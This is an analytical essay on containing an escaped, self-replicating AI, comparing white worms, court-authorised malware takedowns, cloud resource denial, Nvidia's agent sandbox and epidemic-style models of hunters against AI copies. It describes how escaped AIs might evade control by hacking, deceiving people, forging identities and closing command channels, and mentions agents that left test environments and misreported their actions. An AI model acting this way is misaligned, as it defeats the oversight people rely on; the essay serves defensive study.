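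Cisco and Mueller's explanation seems more likely because it accounts for what the connection did. Even so, UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* warns that infected computers restarted at random and ran a file-transfer server their owners had not installed. The worm author's motive remains unknown.

### The anti-Mirai worm

The idea of a protective worm returned in October 2016, after the Mirai botnet used thousands of webcams and similar devices to cut off access to Amazon, Twitter and other sites. Mirai had entered them using the manufacturers' default passwords. Leo Linsky, a software engineer, published code for a worm, based on Mirai's own, that would enter the same devices, change the password to something random or specific to the device, and delete itself. According to Silicon UK's *Developer Pulls Anti-Mirai IoT Worm After Backlash*, Linsky presented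 it as a proof of concept for closed research environments and quickly withdrew it when security experts objected.

In *Could a 'good worm' save the Internet of Things*, Cluley (2016) applied Bontchev's arguments to Linsky's worm. He asked how the worm would distinguish an ordinary webcam from a device running a critical system, and what it would do if it met someone else's anti-worm. He also pointed out that criminals could adapt Linsky's code, just as Linsky had adapted Mirai's. An escaped AI that captured a hunter could adapt the hunter's code in the same way.

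There is no sign that anyone released Linsky's worm, so we cannot tell how well it would have worked. The episode does show why the idea appeals when ordinary repairs are unavailable. Many of the vulnerable devices could not receive updates, as Cluley acknowledged, so the usual advice to patch machines instead could do little for them. Their owners might also never change the password themselves. But the worm would also have locked out any owner who did not know the new password.

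### How far Welchia counts against a better hunter

Supporters of AI hunters can fairly reply that Welchia's anonymous author may have done hardly any testing. A government agency could hire better engineers, examine the code for months, and build a slower scanner. HACCS, with its formal proofs and thousands of simulated networks, was far more careful. Welchia's harm was also mostly temporary, and a single case is weak evidence of how often a well-built hunter would fail.

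But better engineering would not remove every problem that Welchia revealed. The flood became serious only when many copies ran on the same networks, so Welchia's author might have tested a few copies in a laboratory without noticing anything wrong. A hunter could have a similar fault that appears only when many copies are running. Weaver and Ellis also expect that if the fastest kind of worm were modified to adjust to network congestion, it would be considerably slower than a malicious worm that ignored congestion. A government trying to catch an escaped AI would be under pressure to accept the congestion.

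The Navy's experience also counters a common defence of white worms, that they enter only machines a malicious worm would have entered anyway. A reader made this argument in response to *Benevolent Worms*, in which Schneier repeated his case in 2008 in response to Microsoft research on spreading software updates from computer to computer. Several other readers objected that the research was about efficient distribution and did not suggest installing anything without consent. The defence is plausible if both worms use the same flaw, but the Navy's anti-virus software stopped Blaster and let Welchia through, so the white worm harmed a network that its target had failed to enter. An AI hunter could do the same if it used different ways in from those of the escaped AI, or if defenders had learned to block the escaped AI but not the hunter.

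However well it is built, a hunter that spreads by itself also enters machines without their owners' consent. One of Schneier's readers compared a vulnerable machine to a house on fire, whose owner has no right to keep the fire brigade out. The comparison is strong in the kind of emergency that Vermeer describes, where an infected machine endangers everyone else. Few people would let a catastrophe continue because an owner refused access or did not answer an email. The comparison is weaker for machines that the AI has not entered, which a spreading hunter might have to search or pass through. Fire brigades also act under laws that set out when they may enter a building and who is responsible for the damage, whereas a white worm has no such authority in most of the countries it would reach.

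### Where patching cannot replace a hunter

Patching has a weaker record than Weaver and Ellis suggest. Microsoft's patch had been available for about a month when Welchia appeared, yet many government machines still lacked it. The Veterans Affairs official responsible for computer security called his department's patch management "horrendous". Even the Internal Revenue Service, which had automated tools for testing and installing the patch, did not finish in time. Symantec expected large, scattered organisations to need weeks or months to patch. Weaver and Ellis are probably right that a patch can travel faster than a worm, but the delay in 2003 came from testing and installing the patch.

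A more basic problem is that patching prevents infections but does not cure them. Malicious software often disables the defensive programs on a machine it has infected, and Weaver and Ellis concede that patch management cannot reliably recover such a machine. They regard this as a general problem with compromised machines, but it is the central problem for escaped AI, because a clean-up has to remove copies that are already running.

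The alternative also assumes that the person in charge of a machine wants to cooperate. But an escaped AI might rent a server with money it had earned. The AI, or somebody acting for it, would then decide what software runs there, and would have no reason to install a tool that removes the AI. The company that owns the server could still intervene, but some companies would be slow or unwilling. The owner of a stolen machine might want to cooperate but no longer control it. Bontchev's signed invitations would fail here as well. He wanted each machine's administrator to be able to terminate a visiting program by sending an order signed with that machine's private key, but an AI in control of the machine might hold the key and use it to terminate the hunter.

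Weaver and Ellis therefore go too far when they reject white worms "without exception" on the ground that something better is available. An escaped AI may occupy some machines for which defenders have nothing better, though a white worm might not work there. As Weaver and Ellis note, attackers commonly close the flaw they came in through, and sometimes others. This would make it hard for a white worm built from publicly known flaws to get in. The defenders would need a flaw that the AI had overlooked, or a weakness in the AI's own software. They would also have to act early, since even a slightly late white worm saved few machines in Weaver and Ellis's simulation.

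Neither reply answers the objection about unlimited errors. Careful engineering makes a mistake less likely, but a self-spreading program can still carry any remaining mistake to machines that nobody intended to touch, and the lack of a cooperative owner does not prevent this. The objection about testing still holds in a weaker form, because a government could test far more than Welchia's author did but could not reproduce the whole internet. The legal problem remains across borders, since a government can authorise entry to machines in its own territory but not in another country's.

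Consent matters less in a real emergency, and the argument for patching applies mainly to machines the AI has not yet entered. Early in an escape, these would be the great majority. Patching them would leave the AI fewer machines to spread to, whereas a white worm would expose them to a second intruder.

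## The case for defenders that enter only with authority

Most defences that governments and companies have proposed or used fall between patching and white worms. These defences rely on *authorised defenders*, software that acts only where an owner, a provider or a court has given it access. An authorised defender may use AI and be very capable, but it does not copy itself, so its operators decide how many copies run and where.

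Letting defenders enter only with authority limits the damage from a mistake, although the limit can be high. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers that ran its software. But CrowdStrike withdrew the update within two hours, and it could not spread beyond the company's customers.

The three sources of authority cover different machines. An owner can install a defender on their machine or hand it to somebody who will clean it. A company that rents out computers can stop what runs on them. A court can let the police act on a machine whose owner doesn't know it is infected. The same situation led DARPA to plan agents that would work without the owner's help, but the police must show a judge their plan first.

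### Defensive AI as an immune system

Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues that American policy has relied too heavily on keeping advanced chips from rival countries and on trusting AI companies to build safeguards into their models. He wants to add what he calls a digital immune system. Developers would train defensive models on large records of normal activity and known attacks. The models would flag anything unusual and begin to contain it before a human noticed. In an electricity grid, for example, such a model could detect code running silently at a substation before the equipment was damaged.

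Nouri wants to embed these models in the systems they guard, so the comparison with an immune system fits quite well. Immune cells protect the body they belong to and do not chase a germ into the next person. Similarly, no defender would pursue an AI that left a protected machine, but the AI would meet another defender if the next machine had one. The protection depends on how many owners install it. To address this, Nouri asks the US government to give small utilities, schools and local authorities tested tools and help using them.

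Nouri's main concern is people who misuse AI, but a machine has to repel an intruder whoever sent it, so most of the argument also applies to escaped AI. It applies less well to machines that the AI already occupies, because a defender that learns what is normal by watching an infected machine might learn to treat the intruder as normal. Nouri also warns that defensive models would sit deep inside critical infrastructure and need protection against tampering. An escaped AI that took over a defender would gain whatever access the owner had given that defender.

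By the autumn of 2026 the security industry had largely adopted the same view. Bomey and Sabin (2026) report in *The future is AI vs. AI* that executives and researchers want AI to help investigate and stop rogue agents, because hackers and agents now move faster than human teams can respond. Some of these companies sell the tools they recommend, but the July attack on Hugging Face gives the claim some independent support. Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help it analyse what OpenAI's agents had done. Although it had every right to investigate its own systems, safeguards on the American models it tried blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese model. Governments that prefer authorised defenders would need to decide in advance who may use the strongest models for defence.

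Adoption is another difficulty. Bomey and Sabin report that some security teams already struggle with the number of products on offer. Defensive models also need their own computing power, which adds to the cost of every system they monitor.

### Nvidia's quarantine platform

The most concrete product of this kind, the Open Agent Safety Platform, came from the chip maker Nvidia on 28 September 2026. One part, OpenShell, is a program that runs each AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with rules about what the agent may reach. The other, Sentry, checks the agent's activity from a separate chip, the BlueField-4.

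The main idea is to keep the safeguard separate from the agent. NVIDIA (2026) argues that a safeguard should not depend on the agent's cooperation, because agents in the recent incidents had left their test environments and some had misreported what they did. The approach follows the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating each page instead of trusting the people who wrote it. In NVIDIA's largest systems, the BlueField chip sits on the only route between the agent's software and the language model that directs it. An agent that gained control of the main processor would still need that route, and Sentry could close it.

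The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s new platform looks to stop AI agents breaking out of control* (2026) reports that Sentry can isolate and shut down a runaway agent in milliseconds. That would be far quicker than any human response, but it helps only after Sentry recognises that something is wrong. OpenShell is free and also runs on other companies' processors, whereas Sentry needs Nvidia's chip. Customers can install only some parts of the platform, so a company could say it uses the platform without having the independent watchdog.

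Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that everyone should hope agent safety is an engineering problem, since otherwise nobody can solve it. His company's platform is a reasonable way to keep agents contained, but it does much less about agents that have already escaped. A copy running on a stolen television box or an old office server would not be subject to OpenShell or Sentry, and would have no reason to install them. The platform could still limit the computing power available to an escaped population. If the data centres with the best processors all had hardware watchdogs, the copies would have to use mainly weaker machines, where large models run slowly or not at all.

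American officials have encouraged this kind of defence without requiring it. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that three US agencies published ten voluntary practices in October, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that on 18 November Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the White House for faster deployment of defensive AI and for strong security standards for agents. Voluntary practices help the organisations that follow them, but the machines most useful to an escaped AI probably belong to people who will never read the guidance.

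### What courts have allowed the police to remove

Courts can sometimes authorize defenders to act on computers whose owners have not asked for help. Since 2021, US judges have repeatedly let the FBI do this against malicious software. The targets were ordinary malware, so these cases provide little evidence about fighting an AI, but they are the best available record of what defenders with legal authority can achieve on other people's machines.

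Emotet was a botnet that spread through spam email and installed other criminals' software, including ransomware. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how foreign police, working with the FBI, gained lawful access to some of the servers that controlled it. They replaced the malware on those servers with their own file. Infected computers were programmed to fetch updates, so they would download the police file, which cut them off from Emotet's operators.

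The second case concerned web shells, small pieces of code that let an outsider control a server. Hackers had placed them on thousands of email servers running Microsoft Exchange. Microsoft announced the attacks on 2 March 2021, and companies and agencies issued patches, detection tools and advice throughout the month. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained in the United States at the end of March. The Justice Department (2021) explains that the FBI then sent a command through each remaining web shell to delete only that file.

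PlugX was a spying tool that hackers backed by the Chinese government had used since at least 2014. A French security company, Sekoia.io, found a way to command infected machines to delete it. French police led the international operation to remove it. According to the Justice Department, the FBI tested the commands before using them and found that they did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect the contents of files.

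| Operation | Legal basis | Machines | Side effects and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet (January 2021) | US search warrant; foreign police acted on servers in their own countries | About 1.6 million infected worldwide, over 45,000 of them in the US | Other malware stayed on the computers |
| Exchange web shells (April 2021) | US court authorisation | Hundreds of US servers | The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malware |
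| PlugX (August 2024 to January 2025) | Nine US warrants, alongside the French operation | About 4,258 US computers and networks | The FBI reported no effect on legitimate functions |

Police had identified 1.6 million computers as infected in the Emotet case, but it is unclear how many received the new file. Criminals had rebuilt Emotet by November 2021. The FBI said it had removed the web shells from as many Exchange servers as it could, which suggests it may have missed some. In January 2024, a court-approved operation neutralised a Russian military intelligence botnet of several hundred devices in homes and small offices, according to the Justice Department.

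None of these operations seems to have caused anything like the disruption that Welchia did, which also deleted malware from strangers' computers. This is partly the agencies' own assessment, but there are good reasons to believe it. The FBI sent commands only to machines it had identified as infected, each command removed one known item, and nothing it sent could spread. This caution also left many machines vulnerable. After the FBI deleted a web shell from an Exchange server, the server could still contain another intruder or let a new one in.

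A court can also authorize an operation without the owners' consent. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports that the FBI acted without telling the owners or getting their agreement, then tried to notify them by email, sometimes through their internet providers. In the PlugX case, The Record reports that officials were able to delay public disclosure until January, although the first warrant dated from August. Such secrecy makes sense against an opponent that might react, and would matter even more against an AI that reads the news. But it means owners depend on the judge to notice a careless plan.

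A more serious limitation is that all three operations used a channel that the malware provided. Emotet fetched updates, the web shells accepted commands, and PlugX could delete itself on request, so the police did not have to defeat any of them. An escaped AI with its own copy of the weights would not need to accept orders from anyone, and if its software contained such a channel, the AI might find and close it.

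Authorised defenders, however, can get physical access to machines, which a white worm can't. Somebody who controls a building can unplug a computer, erase its disks and install clean software, and the AI can't prevent this however good it is at hacking. Police with a warrant can also seize a server. The method is slow because a person has to visit each machine, but it doesn't require the defender to be cleverer than the AI.

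### Denying computing power

Defenders can also target the computing power an escaped population depends on. A large language model needs powerful processors, and many of these belong to cloud companies that rent them out. Because these companies own the machines, they can refuse a customer or stop a program without a warrant, provided their contracts allow it.

Before renting out a large amount of computing power, a provider can verify who is paying, much as a bank does before it opens an account. An AI with money but no legal identity would then have to forge one or persuade a person to act for it. The provider can also monitor how customers use its machines. It might be suspicious, for example, if several accounts bought large amounts of computing power with cryptocurrency and all ran programs that needed unusual amounts of memory. The provider can then close a suspect account, which stops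 every copy of the AI running there at once, without working out which file contains the AI.

These measures work better against a population that pays for its computing, like the self-funding agents that ITWeb described, than against one that steals it. A hijacked cloud account belongs to a customer who already passed the identity check, and closing it shuts down the customer's business along with the intruder. Machines in homes and offices have no cloud provider, so the nearest company with any control over them is their internet provider.

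The Emotet operation included a modest version of this approach. The FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies that criminals had compromised over 45 internet addresses on their networks. Its staff abroad also alerted authorities in more than 50 countries to several hundred more such addresses. These warnings are easy to send, but they work only if the company that receives them acts on them.

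Denying resources to escaped AIs has a more lasting effect than removing copies one at a time. A cleaned machine may be infected again the next day, but a provider that checks its customers remains harder for escaped AIs to use. If enough providers checked, an escaped population might stop growing even if nobody had found all the copies.

### Borders and unwilling providers

But all of this authority is local. The American warrants for PlugX covered only computers in the United States, and the foreign police in the Emotet case changed files only on servers in their own jurisdictions. The Emotet operation required action in six countries and help from officials in three more, and these countries were all on reasonably good terms. An escaped AI could move to computers in a country that distrusts the government asking for help, or one where the police are slow.

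Even a small refuge abroad could undo much of a clean-up. If a tenth of the copies survived there, they would need only a little over three doublings to restore the original number, provided they could find enough machines. Resource denial helps most at this point, because it makes new machines harder to find in the countries just cleaned up.

Providers may also be unwilling to cooperate. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) explores this in a fictional forecast that branches off from an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, rogue AIs begin to replicate in mid-2026, after somebody publishes a capable open-weight model. About 100,000 copies are running by November, and about a million early in 2027. Governments concentrate on the most harmful copies because eliminating them all would mean shutting down most of the world's data centres.

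One cloud provider in the scenario notices strange accounts and realises that a highly capable AI may be running on its machines. It expects the authorities to confiscate the model without compensation if it reports this, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the weights and sells access to them. Governments later require thorough customer checks, which providers oppose because rogue AIs have become profitable customers. Many of the AIs get round the checks by hacking, stealing identities, or paying and deceiving people who will rent machines for them.

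The scenario is a forecast and provides no evidence that any of this will happen. Its dates already look too early, since there was no public record of any such population by mid-November 2026, let alone one of 100,000. But the provider's motive for staying quiet doesn't depend on the dates. Businesses often don't report a problem when doing so would cost them money. A government could change that incentive by paying providers that report escaped AI and punishing those that hide it, though only within its own territory.

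Ånestrand's argument from numbers is less convincing. Police identified 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet, far more than his 100,000 copies, and could try to disconnect them all by changing files on a few servers, because every infected computer had the same weakness. Copies of the same AI might also share a weakness, and a large population of them could then be easier to fight than a small, varied one. If they don't, defenders would have to remove them machine by machine, and his pessimism would be justified.

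He also assumes that states would launch a fifth of the rogue AIs for cyberwarfare. Better policing does not help against these, because the authority that would have to grant access is the one that launched them. Even the scenario's solution is a form of resource denial. The United States and China install secure hardware to keep rogue AIs away from computing power, but they agree to this only after a much more dangerous AI has escaped.

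### Which escapes authorised defenders could handle

The July attack on Hugging Face is the easiest kind of case because, as Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out, the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. Later cases may be harder. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) covers a paper arguing that the next big risk comes from agents that never stop.

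| Where the copies run | Who could authorise action | Could authorised defenders handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own machines | The developer | Yes, once it notices |
| On rented machines at a cooperative provider | The provider | Yes, if its monitoring finds them |
| On weak devices directed by a model elsewhere | Whoever owns the machine with the model, or a court | Yes, if that machine is in a cooperating country |
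| On stolen machines in cooperating countries | Each owner, or a court | In part, because somebody has to find and clean every machine |
| At a complicit provider, or in a country that refuses to help | Nobody who is willing | No |

The fourth row is probably the most important in practice. Anthropic's experiment with television boxes suggests that copies could run on cheap devices in people's homes, and no police force is used to visiting that many homes. Internet providers could disconnect infected households, but that would cut off the family as well as the AI.

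For the last row, supporters of authorised defenders can propose containment. Network operators elsewhere can refuse traffic from a provider that shelters escaped AI, and they need nobody's permission to do this on their own equipment. The AI could try to route its traffic through other countries, and the provider's ordinary customers would lose their connections too. But blocking one provider does far less damage than Vermeer's shutdown of the whole internet, and the network operators can lift the block if they turn out to be wrong.

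## Whether a hunter released late can catch up

A hunter that spreads by itself could enter machines that no authorised defender can reach, including those of a provider that shelters escaped AI. But a government would almost certainly release it late, because somebody has to notice the escape and persuade others to act, and the escaped population keeps growing in the meantime. Whether the hunter can catch up depends mainly on how fast each side spreads and whether the hunter can take machines that the escaped AI already occupies.

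### The race for vacant machines

Suppose first that hunters cannot remove the AI from a machine, but can enter and protect machines it has not reached. Let a be the number of AI copies, h the number of hunters, and S the number of vacant machines, meaning vulnerable machines that neither side has entered. The spreading rate, β, measures how readily one copy finds and enters a vacant machine. If hunters spread just as fast, the two populations change over time as follows:

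da/dt = βSa

dh/dt = βSh

Hunters and copies grow by the same percentage at every moment and slow down together as the vacant machines run out, so the ratio between them never changes. Under this *head-start rule*, the hunters' final share of the machines equals their share of the combined population at release, h/(a + h).

Suppose a single escaped copy has doubled ten times before anyone responds, giving 1,024 copies. One hunter released at that point is 1 of 1,025 programs, so hunters end up with about 0.1% of the machines. If the government releases 1,000 hunters together, they are 1,000 of 2,024 programs and end up with about 49%.

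| Hunters released together | After 5 doublings (32 copies) | After 10 doublings (1,024 copies) | After 15 doublings (32,768 copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 49% | 3% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 75% |

A government can therefore make up for a delay by releasing more hunters, and a large data centre would help it do so. But each time the target population doubles, it needs twice as many hunters to get the same share. Releasing 100,000 at once also means that any mistake in them is present in 100,000 places before anyone has watched a single hunter on a real network.

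The simulation by Weaver and Ellis can be used to check the head-start rule. It scatters 300,000 vulnerable machines across about 4.3 billion internet addresses, and each infected machine probes 200 addresses a second. A single white worm starts once the malicious worm holds 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the machines. At the three larger shares, the white worm made almost no difference. At 0.01%, or 30 machines, it saved under 3% of the machines in the median of 100 runs. The rule predicts a median of about 2.3% and an average of 1 in 31, or 3.2%. The average is higher because a few lucky runs pull it up.

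Luck matters a great deal when there is only one hunter, because the result depends so much on how soon it finds its first few machines. Weaver and Ellis say a white worm released at the same moment as its target could expect to save half the machines. If each side starts with one copy, that figure is an average over races in which every split is equally likely. A large group of hunters would give a much more predictable result.

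### How long ten doublings would take

The rule counts the delay in doublings, so a delay of a few hours matters much less against a target that spreads slowly. The malicious worm in Weaver and Ellis's simulation doubled about every 50 seconds at first, so it reached 30 machines in about four minutes. An escaped AI takes far longer to copy itself because it has to move a huge file and get it running.

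Palisade built a public simulator that chains copies together, using the replication times and success rates from its experiment. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours in this simulator. That is one doubling every 53 minutes.

Palisade stresses that this is an upper limit. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and at that pace there would be more than 8 billion copies after about 29 hours. The test machines were also easy to break into. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly".

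The projection also depends heavily on the success rate. If each copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, the middle of Palisade's range, and succeeds 81% of the time, one copy becomes about 13,000 in twelve hours, which matches the simulator's total. But 81% is the rate at which Opus 4.6 installed a different and less capable model, and in a real chain that model would have to do the next round of hacking. When Air and colleagues ran chains with the larger Qwen model, its success rate (leaving out refusals) fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though each step also had a different weakness to exploit. At 6%, one copy would become only two or three in twelve hours, and ten doublings would take nearly four days.

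Even the slower pace might leave too little time. A company typically takes ten days to detect an intruder, and in that time the population could double about 27 times, enough to fill any plausible number of suitable machines. The first warning would probably come sooner, because one alert victim could reveal the population. But the copies would keep multiplying while the government confirmed the report and decided whether to release a hunter.

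### A hunter that spreads faster

A faster hunter can overcome a head start. If hunters spread r times as fast as the AI, they multiply by m to the power r in the time the AI takes to multiply by m. In Weaver and Ellis's example, a hunter twice as fast as the AI would end up with about 95% of the 300,000 machines instead of 3%, if luck played no part.

Weaver and Ellis assume equal speeds because whoever writes a malicious worm can copy any technique that makes a white worm faster. One such technique is to prepare a list of vulnerable addresses before release, so the worm doesn't have to search for them. Their assumption is reasonable for two human programmers with time to prepare, but less so for an AI that has just escaped. A government could have spent years surveying the internet, as DARPA planned to do for HACCS.

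However, a responsible hunter would also have to slow down on congested networks and check whether it was allowed to enter each machine, while its target could skip both steps. It is hard to predict which side would be faster, and a small difference in speed could matter more than a delay of several doublings.

### Clearing occupied machines

A hunter that can remove the AI no longer depends on vacant machines. Let κ be the clearing rate, which measures how readily one hunter finds an occupied machine and removes the copy there. The number of copies then changes as follows:

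da/dt = a(βS − κh)

Each copy makes new copies at the rate βS, where S is the number of vacant machines, and hunters remove each copy at the rate κh, where h is the number of hunters. The AI population shrinks only while κh exceeds βS, however many copies there are. If hunters clear occupied machines as readily as the AI enters vacant ones, β equals κ, and the population shrinks whenever hunters outnumber vacant machines.

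Patching therefore helps the hunters too. With 100,000 vacant machines and equal rates, shrinking the AI population would take more than 100,000 hunters. If owners patched nine tenths of those machines, just over 10,000 hunters would be enough.

Under these assumptions, a late hunter eventually wins if it stays on each machine and keeps the AI out. It spreads through vacant and occupied machines alike, so the AI's growth does not slow it down. If there are a million vulnerable machines, 1,024 copies of the AI and one hunter, and both spread at the same rate, the AI holds about half the machines after ten more doublings, and the hunters reach half about ten doublings after that. In between, the AI controls most of the machines for about as long as its original head start, which would be nine hours at the simulator's pace or nearly four days at the slower one. In the kind of emergency Vermeer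 describes, the AI might do its worst damage during that time.

Assuming equal rates also favors the hunter. An escaped AI that repairs the flaw it came in through makes its machine harder to enter, so κ would probably be smaller than β, and an AI that fought back could reduce κ further. If κ were a tenth of β, the hunters would need about ten times as long to take over the occupied machines. If κ were zero, they could compete only for vacant machines, and the head-start rule would apply again.

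The outcome also depends on whether hunters close the entry point after removing a copy. If they don't, each removal turns an occupied machine into a vacant one that the AI can occupy again. Suppose there are 3,000 hunters and 3,000 vacant machines, with equal rates of spread and removal, so the AI population neither grows nor shrinks. If the hunters clear 1,000 machines and leave them open, the number of vacant machines rises to 4,000 and the AI population starts to grow again. It grows even faster if some of the hunters then delete themselves.

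But hunters that stay in place become a problem themselves, because they can end up as widespread as the invader they replaced. In the example with a million machines, they end up on every one. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) describes a similar result for AI agents that pass a harmful input to each other in conversation. A cure eradicates the infection if it spreads faster, but with existing defences of this kind, the cure then takes over the whole system instead of returning the agents to their original state.

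### Models of white worms on networks

These equations let every program reach every machine equally easily. Researchers have also modelled white worms on networks where each machine can reach only some of the others. Xu, Lu and Li (2013), in *A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics*, treat each machine as either secure or compromised. Secure machines clean up their neighbours, and compromised machines attack theirs. Let x be the share of machines that are secure. A function f(x), which rises from 0 to 1, describes how strong the defenders are when they hold that share. If the secure machines are evenly spread, the share changes as follows:

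dx/dt = f(x) − x

The defenders gain ground wherever f(x) is greater than x. Xu and colleagues compared their predictions with simulations of networks of 2,000 machines.

| Strength of the defenders | Secure machines at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gain ground only above a one-third share | 40% | All machines secure |
| Gain ground only above a one-third share | 20% | All machines compromised |
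| Gain ground only above a one-half share | 60% | All machines secure |
| Gain ground only above a one-half share | 40% | All machines compromised |
| Gain ground at every share | 2% | All machines secure |
| Lose ground at every share | 98% | All machines compromised |

If defenders need to hold a certain share of machines before they can win, and they are released late, machines may have to be cleaned by hand until the defenders pass that threshold. If defenders are superior whatever share they hold, a late release hardly affects who wins. When neither side is superior, the outcome also depends on the shape of the network. Defenders may clear some tightly connected clusters and never take others. Where a few machines have most of the connections, whichever side holds them at the start has a significant advantage.

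The model is too favourable to a late hunter because it treats every secure machine as an active defender. Early in an escape, nearly all machines would be free of the AI, but hardly any would be running a hunter. Xu and colleagues also leave measuring f(x) for real systems to others. They show how much a superior hunter could achieve, but give no reason to expect that a hunter would be superior to an escaped AI.

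*Active Cyber Defense Dynamics Exhibiting Rich Phenomena* (Zheng, Lu and Xu, 2015) extended the model by letting attackers and defenders spread through different networks. The two sides can then settle into a lasting mixture or never settle. A small change in conditions can sometimes switch the outcome abruptly. The system can also be chaotic, so that small errors in measuring its current state make accurate prediction infeasible. A government might then be unable to predict whether a release would succeed. Zheng and colleagues want defenders to use self-spreading defensive software only inside their own networks, with firewalls that stop it from leaving.

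Some supporters of white worms try to meet the objection about consent by having the worm first prompt the owner to update the device. *Ethics in rotten apples* (Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues, 2023) models such a worm used against a botnet of household devices. The white worm and the botnet's worm use the same flaw and spread at the same rate. The white worm lies dormant while it waits for the owner to update the device. If the owner does nothing, it becomes active, spreads to other devices and then installs the update itself. The update removes both worms and makes the device immune.

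When every device could reach every other, the white worm eliminated the botnet across a wide range of settings. On a network with uneven connections, more than 20% of the devices were still infected after the white worm had died out. One likely reason is that each update closes the flaw the white worm needs, so it can cut itself off from devices it has not yet reached. The exact figure deserves little weight because the network had few highly connected devices. The number of devices with k connections falls as k to the power −10, far more steeply than in most models of uneven networks.

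Waiting for owners to respond was also risky. If they were slow, the botnet could at some point hold almost every device, even if the white worm later destroyed it. Teixeira, Echegoyen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of defensive and malicious worm co-propagation across networked systems*, found the same conflict in a later model, where limiting a white worm's autonomy or active time significantly reduced its ability to suppress botnets. Vermeer's worry that a controllable hunter might be too weak therefore applies even against a simple worm that cannot adapt.

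*Implementation of White-Hat Worms Using Mirai Source Code* (2024) reports tests of two working worms that researchers at Yamaguchi University in Japan built from Mirai's code. One was a malicious worm with its attack functions removed, and the other was a white worm. The researchers released both on closed networks of 10 and 30 virtual devices. The white worm could displace the malicious one, but not vice versa. After 60, 180 or 300 seconds on a device, the white worm shut itself down without fixing the weakness, which left the device open to both worms again.

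The white worm never eliminated the botnet when its lifespan was 60 seconds. The researchers concluded that it had to hold at least 80% of the devices for at least 300 seconds. This fits the clearing equation, because hunters that leave devices open have to keep the number of vacant ones low until they have found the last infected device. The 300-second figure probably depends on the speed of these worms on a tiny network, so it is a poor guide to AI copies that take most of an hour to install. For one of the tests with 30 devices, the paper reports in one place that the white worm eliminated the botnet after 1,610 seconds, and in another that one device stayed infected.

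### Suppression and eradication

The equivalent of one infected device in 30 would be a good result in farming, where a pest and its enemy can persist together at harmless levels. Models of competing worms can produce a similar balance. Tamimi (2004) modelled a "killer" worm and its target as predator and prey, and found that their numbers could rise and fall in cycles. In such cycles, the predator declines when prey becomes scarce, so the surviving prey can recover.

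Repeated clean-up can also leave a permanent infection. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a worm that spreads between AI agents. Operators occasionally reset the agents, but this doesn't make them immune. The infected share settles at one minus the ratio of the clean-up rate to the spreading rate. If operators clean up half as fast as the worm spreads, half the agents are infected at any time. The projected shares ranged from 37% to 58%, depending on which AI model the agents used.

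A few surviving copies of an AI are more dangerous than a few surviving insects. One copy could grow back to 1,024 in ten doublings, which would take nine hours at the faster of the two rates worked out above and nearly four days at the slower. Guan and colleagues found that individual attacks by their worm were fragile, but the surviving copies kept working through difficult targets until an attack succeeded. The last few copies of an escaped AI could persist in the same way.

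Removing every copy would be very difficult. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and the hunters have a 99.9% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They would miss about ten on average, and the chance of missing none would be about 1 in 22,000. To have a 90% chance of complete removal, their chance of missing each copy would have to be no more than about 1 in 95,000. They might also be unable to confirm success, because a stored copy that isn't running produces no activity to detect.

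Suppression might still be enough if the surviving copies could not increase in number. Even without hunters, an escaped population would lose copies as owners replaced old computers and providers closed accounts. If the remaining copies found new machines more slowly than they lost old ones, they would eventually die out. Patching vacant machines and checking who rents computing power would both slow their spread. But if one copy could do catastrophic harm from a single machine, waiting for the copies to die out would be too dangerous.

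## Whether a hunter can tell its target from lawful software

To clear the last copies of an escaped AI, hunters would have to search a very large number of machines, and most of the AI software on them would be there lawfully. The models of the race between hunters and copies include no lawful software that a hunter could remove by mistake. A real hunter would need to be highly specific to its target, and biologists have long experience of estimating specificity before releasing an organism.

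### How biologists test what an agent will eat

A candidate insect could meet thousands of plant species after its release, but researchers can test only a few dozen. They start with the weed's closest relatives and work outwards, a method the entomologist A. J. Wapshere proposed in 1974. Related plants tend to share the traits a specialised insect uses to find and accept its food. If the insect refuses the weed's close relatives, it will probably refuse more distant plants too, so a short list of tests can support a claim about many untested plants.

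In a no-choice test, researchers shut the insect in with a single plant species, so it has to eat that plant or starve. The plants on which it can complete its life cycle are its *fundamental host range*. In a choice test, researchers offer the insect the target weed alongside other plants, preferably in an open field. This gives a better idea of its *realised host range*, the plants it actually uses in nature.

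An insect's realised range, the plants it uses in the field, is narrower than the range it shows in cage tests. Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues (*Successes We May Not Have Had*, 2014) know of no properly tested insect whose range was wider in the field. A caged insect doesn't need the sights and smells that normally lead it to a host, and it may be sitting on a plant it would never encounter outside.

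Relying on no-choice tests is therefore safe, but it may lead regulators to reject useful agents. American regulators refused to allow the release of the weevil *Ceratapion basicorne* against yellow starthistle, apparently because it could develop on safflower, an oil crop, in a cage. Yet the weevil left safflower alone in five open-field experiments, and nobody had ever reported it on safflower in the part of Eurasia where both are native.

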